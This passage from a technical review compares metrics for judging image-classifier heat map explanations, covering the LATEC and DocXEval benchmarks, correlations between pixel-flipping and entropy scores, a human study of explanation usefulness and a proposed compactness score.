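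Planting a shortcut in a classifier allows an explanation method to be tested against a known answer. The researchers retrained the transformer with a small white circle in every training image of sunglasses, and it then classified all the sunglasses images with a circle correctly. AHA had learned to explain the original transformer, and its map at first highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses. The circle appeared in the map only over further training steps, which used the retrained transformer's output. Without those steps, AHA computes its map from the image and the class alone, so it cannot detect that the classifier has changed.

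## Agreement with other metrics and with human use

Researchers who compare many explanation methods often measure faithfulness and complexity on the same heat maps. They rarely report the correlation between the two kinds of score, but some publish enough results for readers to calculate it.

### Seventeen methods and twenty metrics

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) compared 17 explanation methods using 20 metrics. Their benchmark, LATEC, covers images, 3D volumes and point clouds, with three datasets and three networks for each. Eleven of the metrics, including pixel-flipping, measure faithfulness, and six measure robustness, meaning how little a map changes when the input changes slightly. The other three measure complexity: relevance entropy, sparseness (based on the Gini index) and effective complexity, which counts important features. Because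 the raw scores have different scales, Klein and colleagues combined each metric's scores over networks and datasets, then ranked the methods.

On images, a method's ranks on pixel-flipping and entropy were often far apart:

| Method | Rank on pixel-flipping | Rank on entropy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP Attention | 1 | 12 |
| Expected Gradients | 4 | 17 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 | 2 |
| LRP | 14 | 1 |
| LIME | 17 | 6 |

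LRP Attention combines relevance propagation with the attention weights of a transformer. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines taken from the data.

Klein and colleagues don't report a correlation between the two scores, but their ranks give one of about −0.1 across all 17 methods. Without the three attention methods, which work only on transformers, it is about +0.1. With so few methods, neither value is distinguishable from zero. The two kinds of score mostly agreed in the bird benchmark of Gomez and colleagues, but that benchmark compared only a few methods, all of which produce fairly smooth maps. The agreement seems to disappear when the comparison includes very different kinds of map.

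LRP ranked first on all three complexity metrics but between 11th and 16th on ten of the eleven faithfulness metrics. Klein and colleagues call this a trade-off and suggest that LRP gives relevance to a very small set of pixels, leaving out others that matter. Concentrating the relevance doesn't by itself change the order in which pixel-flipping removes pixels, so for this to explain poor pixel-flipping results, LRP must also have ranked the remaining pixels badly. That could happen if their small relevances were mostly noise.

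The result conflicts with Samek and colleagues' finding that LRP was clearly better than the gradient when they removed squares. On LATEC's version of the same test, the gradient ranked 14th and LRP 15th. LRP's poor rank may be partly due to LATEC's image ranking pooling two convolutional networks with a vision transformer. On transformers, LRP doesn't keep the total relevance constant from layer to layer, and Klein and colleagues found that its rankings there differed strongly from those on convolutional networks.

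The trade-off between pixel-flipping and entropy is not inevitable. DeepLIFT did fairly well on both scores for images, and on point clouds it ranked third of 14 methods on pixel-flipping and first on entropy.

### Compact maps that score as complex

The three complexity metrics in LATEC agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues doubt the metrics' results. Grad-CAM ranked only 11th on entropy and Grad-CAM++ 13th, although their maps look more localised and less noisy than most. Attention maps also ranked as more complex than they look.

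Klein and colleagues point out that all three metrics ignore where the pixels are, so they give better scores to maps that concentrate relevance on the fewest individual pixels. This may work for tiny images such as handwritten digits, but they suspect it fails for larger ones. The earlier example of an enlarged Grad-CAM map shows how big the effect can be.

The three metrics share a flaw, so their agreement is weak evidence that they measure what people find complex. Klein and colleagues recommend developing new metrics or going back to user studies.

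### Correlations in two studies from 2026

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, report correlations for tabular data rather than images. They reason that a good explanation should contain enough information to reconstruct the model's predictions. Their metric turns an explanation into one curve per feature, adds the curves and measures how well the sum reproduces the model's output on new data. They applied it to SHAP, LIME and two methods that plot a feature's average effect.

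They then correlated this metric with five established ones, including faithfulness correlation and relevance entropy, which they call complexity:

| Correlated with their metric | All results pooled | Within one dataset, model and data split |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.628 | 0.452 |
| Relevance entropy | −0.090 | 0.003 |
| Sparseness | 0.190 | 0.012 |

The pooled figures also reflect differences between datasets and models. The last column is more useful for choosing an explanation method, because it compares the four methods on the same model. In that column, entropy and sparseness are unrelated to how well an explanation reproduces the model. Neither column gives the correlation between entropy and the faithfulness correlation metric, and the study didn't include pixel-flipping.

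In a second experiment, Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by adding noise to the curves or shuffling their values, then checked how often each metric scored the intact version as better. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Faithfulness correlation was right in 98% of cases, sparseness in 35% and entropy in 32%.

Noise can improve or worsen the entropy score, depending on how much it changes each feature. In the earlier heat map example, every pixel received noise of the same size, so relevance spread to the background and entropy rose. Selbæk and Hammer scaled the noise to each feature's curve, so unimportant features stayed unimportant while the important ones became more unequal. If two features with a relevance of 2 each change to 3 and 1, the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.56.

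*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky et al., 2026) measured both AOPC and relevance entropy for models that process scanned documents. It compared 13 explanation methods on eight datasets and four models, but calculated rank correlations only within each family of metrics. AOPC correlated strongly with several other faithfulness metrics, including faithfulness correlation. Entropy, sparseness and a third complexity metric had pairwise rank correlations of about 0.54 to 0.66. Effective complexity had almost no correlation with these three, probably because the paper's version perturbs the input while the others use only the relevances.

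Their average ranks suggest more agreement between the two families than LATEC does. Occlusion, feature ablation and raw attention were among the four best methods on both faithfulness and complexity. Occlusion and feature ablation replace parts of the input and record the change in output.

Two features of the set-up may have helped them. Saifullah and colleagues used the same replacement values to compute the explanations and to test them. Similarly, Shapley values did best in the study by Blücher and colleagues when the removal methods matched. Saifullah and colleagues also added up relevances within whole words and image patches before scoring, so fine-grained methods lost some detail. In LATEC, occlusion ranked 16th of 17 on pixel-flipping.

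### Pixel-flipping and entropy on the same maps

Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, give pixel-flipping and entropy scores for the same heat maps. They tested whether the way a network learns affects the quality of its explanations. They trained networks with cross-entropy, the standard objective for classifiers, and with two contrastive objectives, which teach a network to give images of the same class similar internal representations.

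They explained each network with Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM. Eigen-CAM takes the dominant pattern in the last convolutional layer as its heat map. It makes no use of the target class, so its map is the same for every class. These are the results for ImageNet-S50, a set of photographs from 50 ImageNet classes:

| Training objective and method | Pixel-flipping (lower is better) | Entropy (lower is more concentrated) | Similarity to another class's map (lower is better) |
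|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 10.20 | 0.20 |
| Supervised contrastive, Grad-CAM | 0.10 | 9.70 | 0.34 |
| Triplet, Grad-CAM | 0.19 | 10.07 | 0.28 |
| Cross-entropy, Eigen-CAM | 0.18 | 9.66 | Same map |
| Supervised contrastive, Eigen-CAM | 0.13 | 9.40 | Same map |
| Triplet, Eigen-CAM | 0.22 | 10.04 | Same map |

The paper's formula for pixel-flipping measures the drop in output, so a higher score would be better, but the text describes lower scores as better. The text is probably right, because if the scores of 0.10 to 0.22 were average drops, the networks would have remained confident while nearly the whole image disappeared.

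The two scores usually agree about the training objectives. In 11 of the 12 pairs of networks compared using the same explanation method, including those on CIFAR-10, the same network does better on both scores. This doesn't show that the better-scoring network's explanations are more faithful, because contrastive training may instead change how a network responds to damaged images, as Arrighi and colleagues acknowledge.

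The two scores agree less well on which explanation method is better. On ImageNet-S50, Eigen-CAM has lower entropy and Grad-CAM has a better pixel-flipping score for all three networks. On CIFAR-10, Eigen-CAM again has lower entropy throughout, but the two methods' pixel-flipping scores differ by at most 0.01.

Neither score reflects how much the maps change with the target class, which is shown in the last column. The supervised contrastive network has the best pixel-flipping and entropy scores of the three Grad-CAM rows, yet its maps change least with the target class. Eigen-CAM has no target sensitivity, the fault that SSM should detect, but its entropy score is better than Grad-CAM's in every comparison.

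### Do the scores predict what helps people?

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heat maps help people learn how a classifier behaves. Of 1,150 participants recruited online, 723 passed the screening. In each of three rounds, each participant saw five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most conditions, heat maps. They then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without heat maps.

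Hiding the heat maps during the test matters because a map can reveal the prediction without helping people understand how the classifier works. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so they couldn't apply what they had learned from a different kind. One group saw no heat maps, and another saw maps that highlighted visually striking areas but contained no information about the classifier.

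The utility score divides a group's accuracy by that of the group without heat maps, averaged over the three rounds. A score of 1.34 means that the heat maps made people 34% more accurate. Colin and colleagues used three tasks:

| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
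| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the first task, the classifier relied on the background, such as snow, and Grad-CAM helped most. In the second, the useful evidence was in details such as veins and leaf edges, and the gradient did as well as any method. No method helped significantly with the foxes. Only SmoothGrad helped significantly in both of the first two tasks, so Colin and colleagues call it the most useful overall, although Grad-CAM has a higher average score.

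Utility and the deletion score were weakly related, possibly negatively. Some of the least useful methods in the first two tasks had the best deletion scores. This is good evidence against using deletion to predict usefulness in tasks like these, but weaker evidence that better deletion scores make maps less useful. Each task included only six methods, about 30 people tested each one, and the scores for leaves covered a narrow range.

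There is also reason to expect a mismatch, because deletion tests a map against the classifier's output for one image, whereas participants had to learn a rule that applied to new images. A map can correctly highlight a fox's ears without showing whether their shape, colour or size mattered. Colin and colleagues found that heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which may explain the result for the foxes.

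Colin and colleagues measured complexity by the size of each heat map as a compressed JPEG file. In the husky task, simpler maps were clearly more useful. The result for leaves was inconclusive, and the fox task couldn't show a benefit from simplicity because no map helped. They conclude that complexity is weakly linked to utility but can't explain why heat maps fail.

That result doesn't apply to entropy, because a large, smooth blob compresses well but has high entropy. Grad-CAM helped people most in the husky task, yet in LATEC it ranked 11th on entropy, eight places behind Integrated Gradients.

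### A score for legibility

In *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose a score that accounts for how the pixels are arranged. They argue that people find a map easier to read when its strongest pixels cover a small area and form a few solid clusters. They call this ease of reading legibility and consider it only a first step towards understanding.

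Their score, MST-C, works as follows:

1. Ignore the signs of the relevances and keep the strongest 20% of pixels.
2. Draw the tightest outline without dents around these pixels and measure its area, $A$.
3. Connect all the pixels with the shortest possible network of straight lines, called a minimum spanning tree, and measure its total length, $L$.
4. Combine the two measurements.

If $|V|$ is the number of pixels kept and $C$ is the length of the image's diagonal, the score is

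$$\text{MST-C} = C \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{A}} \cdot \frac{|V|}{L}$$

A higher score means a more compact map. If the strongest fifth of the pixels in a 224 by 224 image form a solid square, the score is about 3.2. Spreading the same pixels evenly over the image lowers the score to about 0.6 but doesn't change the entropy.

On PASCAL VOC photographs, Grad-CAM scored 265 on a ResNet and 198 on VGG16, compared with 116 and 118 for Integrated Gradients. Several versions of LRP scored in between. These scores appear to be the formula's result multiplied by 100. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients rank in the opposite order on entropy in LATEC, but the ranking here fits Klein and colleagues' impression that Grad-CAM maps look simple.

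But compactness can also come from the explanation method rather than the model. Grad-CAM scores high partly because it enlarges a coarse grid. One version of LRP scored higher on the ResNet than on VGG16, and Mesgari and colleagues attribute this to dense clusters created by an artefact of the ResNet's shortcut connections. They do not claim that MST-C measures faithfulness.

Unlike entropy, MST-C also depends only on which pixels are among the strongest fifth, not on their exact relevance values. Squaring every relevance therefore leaves it unchanged, even if the map becomes much more concentrated. A map with one intense spot and a map with an evenly highlighted fifth of the image could get the same score.

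Mesgari and colleagues base their claim that MST-C reflects which maps people find legible on earlier perception research and examples. Their experiments instead compare methods, models, other complexity metrics and parameter settings. The human study suggests that compactness will help in some tasks and not others, since Grad-CAM did much better than the gradient in the husky task but slightly worse in the leaf task.

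### Two readings of the disagreement

Metrics may disagree because they are poor indicators of a single property. The best evidence for this comes from metrics that measure nearly the same thing. Pixel-flipping and IROF both remove the most relevant parts of an image first and record the effect on the model, though IROF removes whole segments. In LATEC, LRP Attention ranked first of 17 methods on pixel-flipping but 16th on IROF. Such different rankings of the same maps are hard to explain unless at least one of the tests is misleading.

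For each explanation method, Klein and colleagues checked how often the metrics within a family agreed on its rank significantly more closely than random ranks would. The metrics agreed this closely in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, Gradient × Input, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT.

Some metrics also fail tests with a known answer. In Selbæk and Hammer's experiment, infidelity scored the intact explanation better than an alternative with shuffled values only 35% of the time. Saifullah and colleagues found that the monotonicity metric returned zero for most explanations, because even slight noise in the curve made them fail. These results show flaws in the metrics rather than a different perspective on faithfulness.

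Better measurement sometimes reduces the disagreement, as we would expect if measurement error is the main problem. When Blücher and colleagues combined the two orders of removal, most of the differences between rankings disappeared.

The other reading is that the metrics specify different properties, and people should choose among them according to use. Shanklin and colleagues argue this about faithfulness, because people can use relevances as a ranking or as predictions. A metric that checks the ranking can disagree with one that checks the predictions even in the four-pixel model, where every contribution is known, so better measurement can't remove the disagreement.

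The human study also supports this reading. Grad-CAM works well for finding a biased background, which requires knowing roughly where the evidence is, but learning to classify leaves requires fine detail. A single quality score would rank one method above the other, and that ranking would be wrong for one of these tasks. Averaging metrics has the same drawback, because the result depends on how many metrics of each kind a benchmark happens to include.

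How to interpret a disagreement between metrics depends on whether the difference could matter for someone's purpose. People have reasons to want a ranking in some cases and exact contributions in others. But few have a reason to care whether a test replaces pixels with black or with the mean colour, so a ranking that changes with this choice is better treated as a measurement problem.

By this standard, the disagreement between pixel-flipping and entropy fits the second reading, because someone may need a correct ranking, a concentrated map or both. The 32% result shows that low entropy should not count as evidence of faithfulness.

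The second reading can also protect a bad metric, since a defender can always answer a failed test by saying that the metric measures something else. A metric should therefore have to pass a test of the property it is supposed to measure. Pixel-flipping should be tested on cases with known answers, and entropy by checking whether people find maps with low scores easier to use. Colin and colleagues came closest to testing entropy this way, but they measured file size rather than entropy.
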